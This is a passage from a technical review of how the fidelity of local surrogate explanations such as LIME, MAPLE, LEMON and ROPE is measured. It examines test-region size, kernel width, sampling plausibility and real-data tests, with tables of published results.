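| Music | 0.112 → 0.066 | 41% | 0.18 → 0.14 | 22% |
| Red wine | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 92% | 0.013 → 0.0028 | 78% |

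The penalty also helped MAPLE on every dataset, though on all but one it helped MAPLE less than LIME. The music result is weak because the standard error of MAPLE's score without the penalty is 0.07. On a medical dataset with two classes, the penalty reduced the error for the positive class by 72% for LIME and 49% for MAPLE.

Transfer works here because ExpO's penalty makes the network closer to linear around each record, so any linear surrogate fitted nearby can match it more easily, wherever exactly its points came from. In the LMTE study, the forest was fixed, so a surrogate could only gain on one set of points by fitting that set better than the other. ExpO requires control over training, however, so it can't help an auditor who has to explain an existing model.

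The experiment is also only a partial cross-test, because neither explainer was tested on points from MAPLE's neighbourhood. It isn't clear that the test points matched LIME's own neighbourhood either. On the housing data, LIME's error was 0.14 both at the target and over the test points around it. A line fitted on those test points should pass much closer to the middle of them. An offset produces an equal error everywhere, as with the line fitted to the parabola's wide interval. LIME's equal errors therefore suggest that its fitting points extended well beyond the test region.

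### Fitting one surrogate for many distributions

If the test distribution is uncertain, an analyst can also fit the surrogate with the uncertainty in mind. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) does this with a method called ROPE. For each record $x$ it considers a whole set $\Delta$ of possible shifts and chooses the surrogate with the smallest average worst-case loss:

$$\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\bigl(g(x+\delta),f(x+\delta)\bigr)\right].$$

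The experiments use records from two groups, such as defendants from two US states, and fit each explanation on one group before testing it on both. LIME and SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, each supply a collection of local models, and the prediction for a record comes from the model built nearest to it. For a neural network trained on the bail data, LIME's label agreement falls from 0.79 on the first group to 0.64 on the second, and SHAP's falls from 0.76 to 0.66. The agreement for a collection of ROPE rule sets falls less, from 0.82 to 0.77.

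The ranking of LIME and SHAP reverses between the two groups on all three datasets. In the bail and school data, LIME leads on the first group and SHAP on the second. In the health data, SHAP leads on the first and LIME on the second. The gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03, so this is much weaker evidence of a reversal than the LMTE table.

The paper measures robustness by the percentage drop in fidelity from the first group to the second, which favours surrogates that score poorly on the first. On the school data, a single ROPE logistic regression scores 0.57 on both groups, a drop of zero, while LIME falls from 0.68 to 0.57, a drop of 16%. LIME is clearly better on the first group and just as faithful on the second. On the bail data, LIME's drop is almost six times as large as that of the single ROPE model, but LIME still agrees with the network more often on the second group (0.64 against 0.59).

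## How the size of the test region changes the score

Two analysts who use the same generator can still get different scores for the same surrogate if one tests it close to the target instance and the other over a wider area. The reason is that a fidelity score is an average. Divide a test neighbourhood into regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$ that do not overlap. Let $\mu(A_k)$ be the share of test points in region $k$, and let $D_k(g)$ be the surrogate's mean squared disagreement with the black box there. As Burger writes it, the overall score is

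$$D(g)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_k(g).$$

A region with few test points hardly affects the total, however badly the surrogate does there. Label agreement splits up in the same way. RMSE does not, because it is the squared errors that average, not their roots. Skill, which compares the surrogate's disagreement with that of a reference predictor $r$, is also a weighted average of regional skills, but the weights are

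$$w_k=\frac{\mu(A_k)\,D_k(r)}{D(r)}.$$

A region therefore counts for more in the skill score if it holds many points or if the reference does badly there.

The share of test points at each distance from the target usually follows from geometry rather than a deliberate choice. If the points fill a ball around the target evenly, a fraction $2^{-d}$ of them lie within half its radius, where $d$ is the number of features. That is a quarter of the points with two features and about 0.1% with ten. With ten features, a score "within radius 1" therefore depends almost entirely on points more than 0.5 from the target.

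### Errors near the target

Burger's experiment on the interlocking crescents measures how much an overall score can leave out. Burger chose targets on the decision boundary of a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. To find them, Burger laid a fine grid over the 2,000 data points, kept the grid points where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, and picked 50 of them at random. Around each target, Burger sampled points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 per feature to fit a logistic regression, then sampled 4,500 new points from the same distribution to test it. The last column gives the skill relative to a constant.

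| Distance from target | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Contribution to overall score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Disagreement near the target is twice the overall figure, but the inner region contributes only 9% of the total. If the surrogates had matched the network perfectly there, the overall score would have improved only from 0.054 to 0.049. Burger resampled the 50 targets and found a 95% interval of 0.042 to 0.069 for the gap between the inner and overall scores, so a few unusual targets do not explain the gap. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its hard labels barely changed the inner score.

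Two features of the design make the contrast sharper than it would often be. The crescents are only about three units wide and one and a half high, so a standard deviation of 1 spreads the fitting points over most of the dataset and makes the "local" surrogate nearly global. The targets also lie exactly on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest. For a target deep inside one crescent, the surrogate would probably match the network more easily in the inner region than farther out. So the experiment shows that a surrogate can score well overall and still agree poorly with the network near the target, but not that agreement is usually worse there.

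With more features, a smaller share of the test points would fall in the inner region. A two-dimensional normal distribution puts 4.3% of its points within 0.3 of its centre. With five features, the share would be about one in 8,000, so a test set of 4,500 points would contain, on average, less than one point from the inner region.

The overall score sets an upper bound on each regional score. No term in the sum is negative, so $D_k(g)\le D(g)/\mu(A_k)$. For Burger's inner region the bound is $0.054/0.043$, or about 1.25, which is useless because the squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

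In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) turn the same inequality into a guarantee. They use yes-or-no features and a linear surrogate that depends on at most $k$ of them and matches the black box exactly at the target. Their generator changes each feature with a probability that falls as a concentration setting $c$ rises, and at $c=0$ it changes half of them on average. The region of interest is the set of points where the surrogate gives the same output as at the target. It includes every point where those $k$ features are unchanged, so a generated point falls in it with probability at least $(1+e^{-c})^{-k}$. If one predicts the target's output throughout the region, the average error relative to the black box is therefore at most $(1+e^{-c})^k$ times the overall fidelity error.

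For five features and $c=0$, the factor is 32, so a fidelity error of 0.02 allows a regional error as high as 0.64. At $c=3$, where the test points stay closer to the target, the factor is 1.28, and the same fidelity error limits the regional error to 0.026.

### Fidelity in a ball of chosen radius

Eight years before Burger's experiment, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) scored surrogates on points spread evenly through a ball around the target, a measure they call local fidelity, in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. The analyst picks the ball's radius after fitting the surrogate, so the radius doesn't affect the fit. They express the radius as a fraction of the distance from the target to the farthest record in the dataset. They measure agreement with the AUC, the chance that the surrogate gives a higher output to a random point from one class than to a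 random point from the other.

LIME was used to explain three predictions of a random forest on the interlocking crescents, and local fidelity was plotted against the radius. Fidelity was clearly worse at small radii than at large ones. A plot of the surrogates suggests that this is because LIME missed the local shape of the forest's boundary. The three targets lie near parts of the boundary with different slopes, but LIME drew lines with similar slopes for all three, close to the line one would draw through the whole dataset.

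Laugel and colleagues' remedy, Local Surrogate, moves the fitting neighbourhood to the boundary. It searches in growing spheres around the target until it finds a nearby point with a different label, then draws the fitting points evenly from a ball around that point so that both labels are present. The researchers compared it with ordinary LIME and with LIME at a narrower kernel width, tuned for each dataset. The paper's table gives average local fidelity at a radius of 0.05, although its text gives the radius as 0.2 for the crescents.

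| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the crescents, narrowing the kernel gives nearly all of the improvement. On the four real datasets, it raises the score by at most 0.03, while moving the sampling to the boundary adds another 0.09 to 0.15. The test favors Local Surrogate because a small ball around the target often lies inside or beside the ball on which Local Surrogate was fitted. But that advantage is useful to anyone who wants to know about the nearest boundary.

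If the radius is so small that the ball does not reach the boundary, all its points have the same label and the AUC is undefined. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that such radii give an inadequate level of locality, but they don't explain how they handle the affected targets in their averages.

### Kernel width, and why narrower is not always more faithful

LIME controls locality through the kernel width, which defaults to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 2.4 for ten features. In the textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper varies the width for a random forest trained on wave-shaped data. At one target where the wave is falling, a width of 0.08 gives a slope of −4.5, which follows the forest. A width of 2 gives an average slope of 0.64, which has the wrong sign.

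The narrowest kernel is not always the best choice, even though a smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough region. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that $R^2$ fell steadily as the kernel widened on a toy problem with one feature, while the coefficients became more stable from one run to the next. On the wine data, Gaudel and colleagues found that the coefficients of LIME's surrogate for a random forest collapsed to zero at a width of 0.1. For the two wines whose curves they plot, $R^2$ never rose above about 0.6 at any width, and it did not change steadily in either direction.

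The number of features probably accounts for much of the difference. If LIME draws 5,000 points with a standard deviation of 1 around a target, about 400 of them fall within 0.1 of the target when there is one feature. With the wine data's 13 features, the expected number is effectively zero. That leaves only the target itself, which isn't enough to estimate a slope.

LIME's ridge penalty makes the collapse worse. Take one feature, put the target at zero, and let the black box be a straight line of slope $b$ through it. The surrogate's slope $\beta$ minimises $\sum_i\pi_i(bz_i-\beta z_i)^2+\lambda\beta^2$, where $\pi_i$ is the weight of point $z_i$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The solution is

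$$\beta=b\,\frac{S}{S+\lambda},\qquad S=\sum_i\pi_i z_i^2.$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $S=100$, the surrogate recovers 99% of the true slope. If a narrow kernel shrinks the weights until $S=0.01$, the surrogate recovers only 1%, even though the black box is linear and the ideal surrogate would have no error.

Visani and colleagues would drop the penalty, which exists to handle noisy data, because the black box's outputs contain no noise. This removes the shrinkage, but nearby points remain scarce. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) tried dropping the penalty for images, where LIME switches segments of the picture on and off, and found only a modest gain in stability. For a picture with 20 segments and LIME's default width for images, 0.25, a sample with one segment off has a weight of about one in ten million. Only about one sample in 50,000 has so few segments off.

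*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted for real data, where the correct answer is unknown. *OptiLIME* lets the user set a minimum $R^2$, such as 0.9, and searches for the largest width that reaches it, which gives the most stable explanation at that level of fidelity. *Green LIME* (2025) uses this search but calls it inefficient because it runs LIME repeatedly for each target. Choosing by $R^2$ is also partly circular, because LIME scores each width on points weighted using that same width.

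### Sampling where the explanation should apply

The sparse data have a direct remedy, which is to draw the points from the intended region in the first place. Tan and colleagues fold the weights into the generator. If LIME draws from a distribution $P$ and weights by $\pi$, they draw instead from

$$\tilde P(z)=\frac{\pi(z)\,P(z)}{\int \pi(t)\,P(t)\,dt}$$

and count every point fully. For example, suppose LIME draws each feature around the target with a standard deviation of 1 and uses a kernel width of 0.5. The product of the weight and the density is then a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one third. With the wine data's 13 features, 5,000 points from this distribution have a combined weight of 5,000, against about 0.003 for the same number of LIME's points.

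In their image experiments, LIME was still unstable at the default width with more than 2,000 samples. Across random seeds, its lists of the 20 most important segments had an average overlap of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reweighted sampler gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero.

Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME follows the same principle by drawing points at a distance comparable to the width. As the width shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients approach the black box's gradient (its rate of change) at the target instead of collapsing. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, the average $R^2$ was 0.79 with s-LIME and 0.31 with LIME. However, each score was measured at the width where that method did best on average, so the two scores may be for regions of different sizes.

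Better sampling did not help with a random forest on the same data, where both methods scored 0.30. A forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A very local surrogate should therefore have zero coefficients, which would make it perfectly faithful but useless. Gaudel and colleagues recommend a larger width or a rule-based surrogate in such cases. For a deep network on time-series data, the best width differed by a factor of 200 among the three targets they plot, so a single width for a whole dataset can be wrong for most of it.

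LEMON's ball sampler draws a random direction, then a distance, and places a point there. The distance comes from the cumulative distribution

$$F(r)=\frac{\int_0^r K(s)\,s^{d-1}\,ds}{\int_0^{r_{\max}} K(s)\,s^{d-1}\,ds},$$

in which $K$ is the distance kernel and $r_{\max}$ the radius of the ball. The factor $s^{d-1}$ is there because a thin shell has more room the farther out it lies. With a flat kernel the points fill the ball evenly, and with LIME's bell-shaped kernel they thin out towards the edge.

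### Does the ranking hold across widths?

*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, from December 2025, compares LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on 90 combinations of five datasets, three black boxes and six kernel widths. HF-LIME's surrogate, MARS, is a sum of hinge functions, which are flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other. For each combination, the 50,000 test points lie within a radius that would contain 99.9% of a normal distribution of that kernel width. HF-LIME's RMSE is on average 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's.

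The test points come from the ball sampler, so only LIME is tested on another method's neighbourhood. This has little effect at narrow widths but a large one at wide widths. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, so do LIME's points, and weighting can only reduce their effective spread. At a width of 4, the ball sampler's points have a standard deviation of about 4 per feature, so LIME's surrogate has to extrapolate far beyond the points it was fitted to.

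Breaking the published averages down by width brings this out. Each row averages the 15 combinations of dataset and black box.

| Kernel width | LEMON's RMSE below LIME's | HF-LIME's RMSE below LEMON's | Same gap in RMSE points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 47% | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 48% | 41% | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 37% | 0.046 |
| 1 | 21% | 28% | 0.047 |
| Default (2.3 to 4.2) | 56% | 17% | 0.027 |
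| 4 | 69% | 22% | 0.042 |

LEMON's advantage over LIME is smallest at a width of 1 and grows as the test region gets narrower or wider, probably because LIME has too few nearby points at narrow widths and is tested outside its fitting region at wide ones. The breast-cancer dataset is the exception at width 1. LEMON's RMSE is still 43% to 73% lower there because the dataset has 32 features, which leaves LIME's points sparse. The overall figure of 47% for LEMON against LIME therefore reflects both a real weakness, LIME's shortage of nearby points, and an unsuitable test at wide widths.

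The ranking changes little across the 90 combinations. LIME always comes last, and HF-LIME beats LEMON in 83, ties in five and loses in two, although the paper states that HF-LIME has the lowest error throughout. HF-LIME's lead over LEMON depends on the region's width and the unit of measurement. As a percentage, the lead is largest in the smallest region, where both methods have little error. In RMSE points, it is largest at widths of 0.5 and 1. A reader using LIME's default width can expect HF-LIME to improve on LEMON by about 17%, not 32%.

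Some of the widest test regions are also the easiest to approximate. For a naive Bayes classifier on the breast-cancer data, LEMON's RMSE is 0.263 at width 1 and 0.001 at the default width of 4.2. The classifier probably gives one label a probability near 1 across almost all of the wider region, so a constant would fit it just as well. LIME's RMSE at width 4.2 is 0.513 because its surrogate slopes where the classifier's output is flat.

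These scores still do not show how far any one surrogate can be trusted, because the fitting region and the test region grow together. On the wine data, the test radius is 0.6 at the narrowest width and 23.5 at width 4, and the analyst fits a new surrogate at each width. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* does not test a surrogate fitted at one width using the test radius for another.

### A curve instead of one number

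An analyst can answer that question by fitting the surrogate once, testing it at a series of radii and plotting the scores. Laugel and colleagues' plots for LIME have this form. The two straight lines fitted to the parabola $f(x)=x^2$ give a small example. Line A was fitted to inputs within 1 of the target at $x=1$, and line B to inputs within 0.5. On a test interval that reaches a distance $h$ to either side, a line that misses the target by $m$ has a mean squared error of

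$$\frac{h^4}{5}-\frac{2m h^2}{3}+m^2,$$

with $m=1/3$ for line A and $m=1/12$ for line B.

| Test distance $h$ | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target alone) | 0.111 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.151 |

Line B is the more faithful surrogate up to a distance of 0.79, and line A is more faithful beyond it. Testing at a single radius would have hidden this crossover. Line A has its lowest error at a distance of 0.75 and line B at 0.37, both somewhat more than the standard deviation of the fitting points (0.58 and 0.29), so a surrogate does not necessarily do best at the target or at the edge of its fitting region. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern on images, with local fidelity peaking at radii larger than the sampler's standard deviation. The peak also moved when they replaced the normal distribution with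 a uniform or Laplace one of equal spread, so matching the width setting to the radius of interest does not ensure that fidelity peaks there.

With many features, nearly all the points in a ball lie near its surface, so each score on a curve over whole balls mostly reflects those points. Scoring separate shells, with the same number of test points in each, avoids this and lets the reader weight the shells differently later. A second curve for a constant predictor would show in which shells agreement is easy. Both additions require only extra queries to the black box.

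One can also set a limit on the error and find how far from the target the surrogate stays within it. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around the target in which the gap between surrogate and black box never exceeds a limit, 0.25 in their main experiments. Their algorithm queries points in a box to find the one with the largest gap. If that gap is within the limit, the algorithm tries a larger box, and otherwise a smaller one. A finite number of queries can miss a point that exceeds the limit, so the result holds only with high probability. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) requires the surrogate to stay within a given limit on only part of the box's volume, for example 99%.

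A worst-case limit on the surrogate's error is strict when there are many features. In one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' tests, the black box has a slope of 1 in every feature near the target, and the surrogate has a slope of 0.75. With one feature, the largest box that meets the limit extends 1 unit to either side of the target. With ten features it extends only 0.1, because the ten small errors add up in the corners. Few test points would fall in those corners, so they would barely affect an average over the box.

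Dhurandhar and colleagues also use the width of the box to compare explanation methods. On their image and tabular data, LIME's boxes were typically much wider than SHAP's. A constant surrogate also has a box, which is wide wherever the black-box model's output barely changes. The width of that box would be the natural baseline for judging LIME's advantage over SHAP.

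## Testing surrogates on real data

A test region of the right size can still be full of inputs that nobody will ever submit. Most tests still use generated points, including those in two recent papers, *ABLE* and *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. A real-data test instead compares the surrogate with the black box on recorded observations that were not used to fit the surrogate. The records do not need outcomes, because fidelity measures how closely the two models agree, so a loan application still awaiting a decision works as well as one from ten years ago.

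### Impossible points and rare points

Burger measured how often generators produce impossible inputs, using five numerical features from the Adult census data: age, education level, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. A point counted as impossible if its age, gain or loss was negative or its weekly hours fell outside 0 to 168. Burger drew 5,000 points around each of 250 target records with each of three generators. Adding normal noise to each feature separately produced impossible points 72.9% of the time. Adding noise that kept the covariances, so that features rose and fell together as they do in the training data, produced them 73.2% of the time. Resampling the 150 nearest training records produced none.

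Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. Many people have neither, and noise around zero is negative half the time. For a target with neither, the chance of at least one negative value is $1-0.5\times0.5=0.75$. Keeping the covariances cannot fix this, because a normal distribution around zero extends below zero whatever its correlations. With a correlation of −0.03 between gains and losses, the chance would rise to 75.5%.

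The rate of impossible points depends heavily on the choice of features. With six features from the Adult dataset, of which only age and working hours were numerical, LIME's own generator broke a physical limit in 0.2% of its points. Another check found that 4.5% of the points broke the dataset's selection rules, such as the requirement that people be over 16, but a 15-year-old is still physically possible. In 99.9% of the points, age or working hours was a fraction where the dataset has whole numbers, which is harmless for most purposes.

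Rare points are a separate problem from impossible values. Burger took two features with a correlation of 0.95 and called a point rare if it lay in a part of the distribution as sparse as the sparsest tenth. When the noise had half the features' standard deviation, 38% of the points were rare with independent noise and 1.2% with noise that kept the covariances. In a breast-cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated, and the shares were 66% and 12%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both were about 7%. Keeping covariances therefore prevents many odd combinations but still allows impossible values, such as negative gains. Replacing negative gains with zero would remove those values but leave the odd combinations.

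The black box returns an output even for an impossible point. A random forest splits only between values that occur in its training data, so it treats a capital gain of −5,000 the same as a gain of zero. Around a target with no gains, changes in capital gain would therefore have no effect on the forest's output for half the noisy points, and a linear surrogate would average this flat response with the response to positive gains. A neural network's output can keep changing below zero and could be almost anything there. Burger fitted no surrogates in this experiment, so it does not show how much such points reduce fidelity.

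### Scoring the plausibility of a neighbourhood

CALIME, a variant of LIME, tries to avoid implausible points by modelling how features depend on one another. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old whose education ended at high school. To explain the refusal, LIME may generate a 24-year-old with a doctorate. CALIME first searches the data for causal links, such as one from age to education. It then draws new values for features with no causes in the data and predicts the others from their causes, so education changes only when age does.

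Cinquini and Guidotti check the plausibility of each neighbourhood in four ways. They measure the distance from each generated point to the nearest real record, count outliers with three detectors, compare the distributions, and train a classifier to tell generated points from real ones. The table gives the average distance to the nearest record, where lower is better. F-LIME draws its points from a CTGAN, and D-LIME uses a cluster of similar training records.

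| Dataset | LIME | CALIME | F-LIME | D-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.193 |
| Red wine | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.213 | 0.207 |
| Image segments | 0.608 | 0.487 | 0.553 | 0.610 |
| Breast cancer | 0.340 | 0.298 | 0.338 | 0.393 |

CALIME's points are the closest to real records on all four datasets and include the fewest outliers on three. The other two checks are harder to interpret because Cinquini and Guidotti treat lower scores as better, yet by their definitions both scores rise when generated points are harder to distinguish from real ones. If lower is better, F-LIME beats CALIME on the classifier test for three of the four datasets.

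D-LIME takes its points from training records, so they should be among the most plausible, but on three datasets they lie farther from the nearest record than LIME's random points do. A plausibility score needs a baseline from real data. Burger provides one for a different detector, which flags points that lie unusually far from their 15 nearest records. It flagged 35.9% of LIME's points, 10.1% of held-out real records and 4.2% of resampled points. The resampled points look more ordinary than real records, probably because a target's nearest neighbours tend to come from crowded parts of the data. A very low rate can therefore mean that a generator leaves out unusual records.

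CALIME also has a higher $R^2$ than LIME on all four datasets, by 0.004 on banknotes and by 0.194 on red wine. But Cinquini and Guidotti compute $R^2$ on each method's own fitting points, so CALIME's points may just be easier to fit. A test on real records is needed to show whether plausible fitting points produce surrogates that are more faithful on such records.

### One surrogate and six samplers

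Burger's third experiment tested surrogates on real data. The black box was a random forest of 100 trees trained on six features from the Adult dataset. Burger explained 250 of its predictions, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data, and changed only the sampler from one surrogate to the next.

The first sampler resampled the 150 nearest training records, and the second did the same with new random draws. Three others started from the resampled records and shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all of them. Shuffling keeps each feature's local values but breaks up the combinations, so one neighbour's occupation may end up with another's marital status. The sixth was LIME's own generator, which draws on the whole training population. Burger tested all six surrogates on the 50 held-out records nearest to the target.

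| Sampler | Squared disagreement on real neighbours | Absolute error at the target | Different top feature from first sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | n/a |
| Resampled again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 18% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20% |
| LIME's own generator | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90% |

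Squared disagreement was nearly three times as high with LIME's sampler as with resampling. On the probability scale, the typical gap was about 0.13 rather than 0.08. Squared disagreement was higher with LIME's sampler in all ten splits, by 0.0075 to 0.0138, so a lucky split cannot explain the difference. But all the splits come from one dataset, so they do not show whether the result would hold on another.

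Shuffling all the columns breaks up real combinations of features, as LIME's generator does, but it raised the disagreement by only 0.00014, about 1% of the gap between LIME and resampling. Most of the gap probably comes from where LIME's points lie and how widely they spread. Burger does not attribute it to any single cause, because LIME's generator differs from the others in several respects. Some of LIME's error also comes from surrogate outputs below 0 or above 1, which cannot be probabilities. On the real neighbours, these made up 18% of its surrogates' outputs, compared with 4% for resampling, and moving them to the nearer limit would have brought them closer to the forest's outputs.

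The test also favours resampling. The training set held 60% of the data and the test set 20%, so 150 training neighbours and 50 test neighbours are the same share of their sets and, on average, reach equally far from the target. The resampled surrogates are therefore scored on fresh points from nearly their own neighbourhood, while LIME is scored on a neighbourhood other than its own. This made the direction of the result predictable, so only its size is informative. Burger did not score the surrogates on LIME's points, where the order might well have reversed.

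The experiment also does not compare the surrogates with a constant prediction. If the forest's outputs had a standard deviation of 0.2 among the 50 neighbours, disagreements of 0.0064 and 0.0172 would correspond to $R^2$ values of 0.84 and 0.57. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the $R^2$ values would be 0.36 and −0.72, so LIME's surrogate would do worse than a constant.

### Testing a neighbour's explanation

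A real-data test can also check whether one person's explanation applies to another. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020) propose explaining a new case by reusing the explanation of the closest training record, which avoids fitting another surrogate. This works only if the reused surrogate matches the black box on the new case.

Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, measure this with generalised infidelity. For a set of $n$ test records, let $N(x)$ be the nearest other records to $x$ and $g_{x'}$ the surrogate fitted for neighbour $x'$. Then

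$$\mathrm{GI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{|N(x)|}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\bigl|f(x)-g_{x'}(x)\bigr|.$$

Ordinary infidelity uses the record's own surrogate, $g_x(x)$, instead of its neighbours' surrogates. The instability score in *ExplainReduce* is closely related, but it tests one surrogate at five neighbours rather than the neighbours' surrogates at one record.

A surrogate that always returns the black box's output for the record it explains has an ordinary infidelity of zero, but its generalised infidelity is the average gap between the black box's outputs for neighbouring records. An explanation whose generalised infidelity is no lower than this gives no useful information about how the features matter for neighbouring records.

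LINEX, the method in the same paper, is meant to produce explanations that hold across neighbours. In its basic form, it fits a linear model to each of two random resamples of the generated points. If a feature's two coefficients have opposite signs, LINEX drops the feature; otherwise it keeps the smaller coefficient. The table compares LINEX with LIME, with MAPLE, which uses real records, and with MeLIME, which uses a generator trained on the data. Each number is an average over several kernel widths, and lower is better.

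| Dataset | Method | Error with the record's own explanation | Error with a neighbour's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | LIME | 0.015 | 0.132 |
| Iris flowers | MAPLE | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Iris flowers | LINEX on MAPLE's points | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Medical survey | MAPLE | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| Medical survey | LINEX on MAPLE's points | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| Film reviews | MeLIME | 0.029 | 0.391 |
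| Film reviews | LINEX on MeLIME's points | 0.053 | 0.361 |
| Clothing images | MeLIME | 0.001 | 0.277 |
| Clothing images | LINEX on MeLIME's points | 0.100 | 0.304 |

On the flowers and the film reviews, LINEX does worse when each record is tested with its own explanation but better when it is tested with its nearest neighbour's. On the medical survey and the clothing images, LINEX does better on both tests. Errors of 0.3 or 0.4 with a neighbour's explanation may mean that the nearest record is still far away. For example, two film reviews can be each other's nearest neighbours in a test set and have few words in common.

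The ranking of methods changes more sharply in a study of black boxes that output the distance between two inputs, such as two patients or two sentences. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) compares four explanation methods on three datasets. JSLIME had the lowest error on all three when each pair was tested with its own explanation. When each pair was tested with the explanation of the nearest other pair, JSLIME ranked second on medical records, third on sentences and last on iris flowers, where its error rose from 0.026 to 1.208. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect that JSLIME overfits because its coefficients are unconstrained.

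They also state that all the black boxes' outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a constant prediction of 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5. On the iris data, all four methods had larger errors than that, from 0.676 for the best to 1.208 for JSLIME. The iris ranking therefore compares explanations that are all useless for a neighbouring pair.

### Explanations fitted on a limited set of records

Methods such as MAPLE and Burger's resampling fit all their surrogates to the same limited collection of real records. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) examines how well such surrogates match the black box on records outside that collection. This question matters little for LIME, which fits its surrogates to randomly generated points, because an analyst who only needs a surrogate to match the black box on the same kind of points can always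 generate more.

Li and colleagues start from the usual definition of neighbourhood fidelity, which draws a record $x$ from the data distribution $D$, fits a surrogate there and tests it on points $x'$ from a neighbourhood $N_x$:

$$\mathrm{NF}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x')-g_x(x'))^2\bigr].$$

Their own measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, swaps the two roles:

$$\mathrm{MNF}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr].$$

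The surrogate for the generated point is now tested at the real record. This resembles generalised infidelity, except that the neighbour whose explanation is being tested need not be real. Both measures are errors, despite their names, so lower is better.

Their theorem bounds the mirrored error on new records. Let $S$ be the $m$ records available for fitting, $\mathcal{R}_S$ a standard measure of how easily the class of simple models can fit random noise on them, and $\rho_S$ the "disjointedness factor", which measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. With high probability,

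$$\text{MNF on new records}\le\text{MNF on }S+O(\rho_S\,\mathcal{R}_S\ln m).$$

The factor $\rho_S$ is 1 if all the neighbourhoods coincide and $\sqrt m$ if none of them overlap, while $\mathcal{R}_S$ typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. In a simple case that Li and colleagues work out, each neighbourhood covers a share $p$ of the data and $\rho_S$ equals $1/\sqrt p$. The product is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{pm}},$$

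and $pm$ is just the number of records in a neighbourhood. With 10,000 records and neighbourhoods of 1%, each surrogate has 100 records and the extra term is about 0.1, leaving out constants and the logarithm. If each neighbourhood contains a single record, the term is about 1 and the bound promises almost nothing. Wide neighbourhoods make this term small, but a simple model then has more trouble fitting the records in the first place.

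Li and colleagues looked for this trade-off in neural networks trained on several UCI regression datasets. They split the networks' test data in half, fitted linear surrogates on one half and tested them on the other. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the fitting half always rose, while the error on the other half always fell over some range of widths. In most of the plots, the gap between the two errors narrowed. An analyst who chose the width by fitting error alone would therefore pick the narrowest neighbourhood, even where a wider one gives better surrogates for new records.

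If the records in $S$ also trained the black box or determined the neighbourhoods, the theorem's bound needs a further term for the complexity of the black box. This would apply to Burger's resampled neighbourhoods, since the forest and the surrogates used the same training set. The bound also covers only the average over explanations, so any single explanation can be much worse. In high dimensions, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial.

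### Too few records near the target

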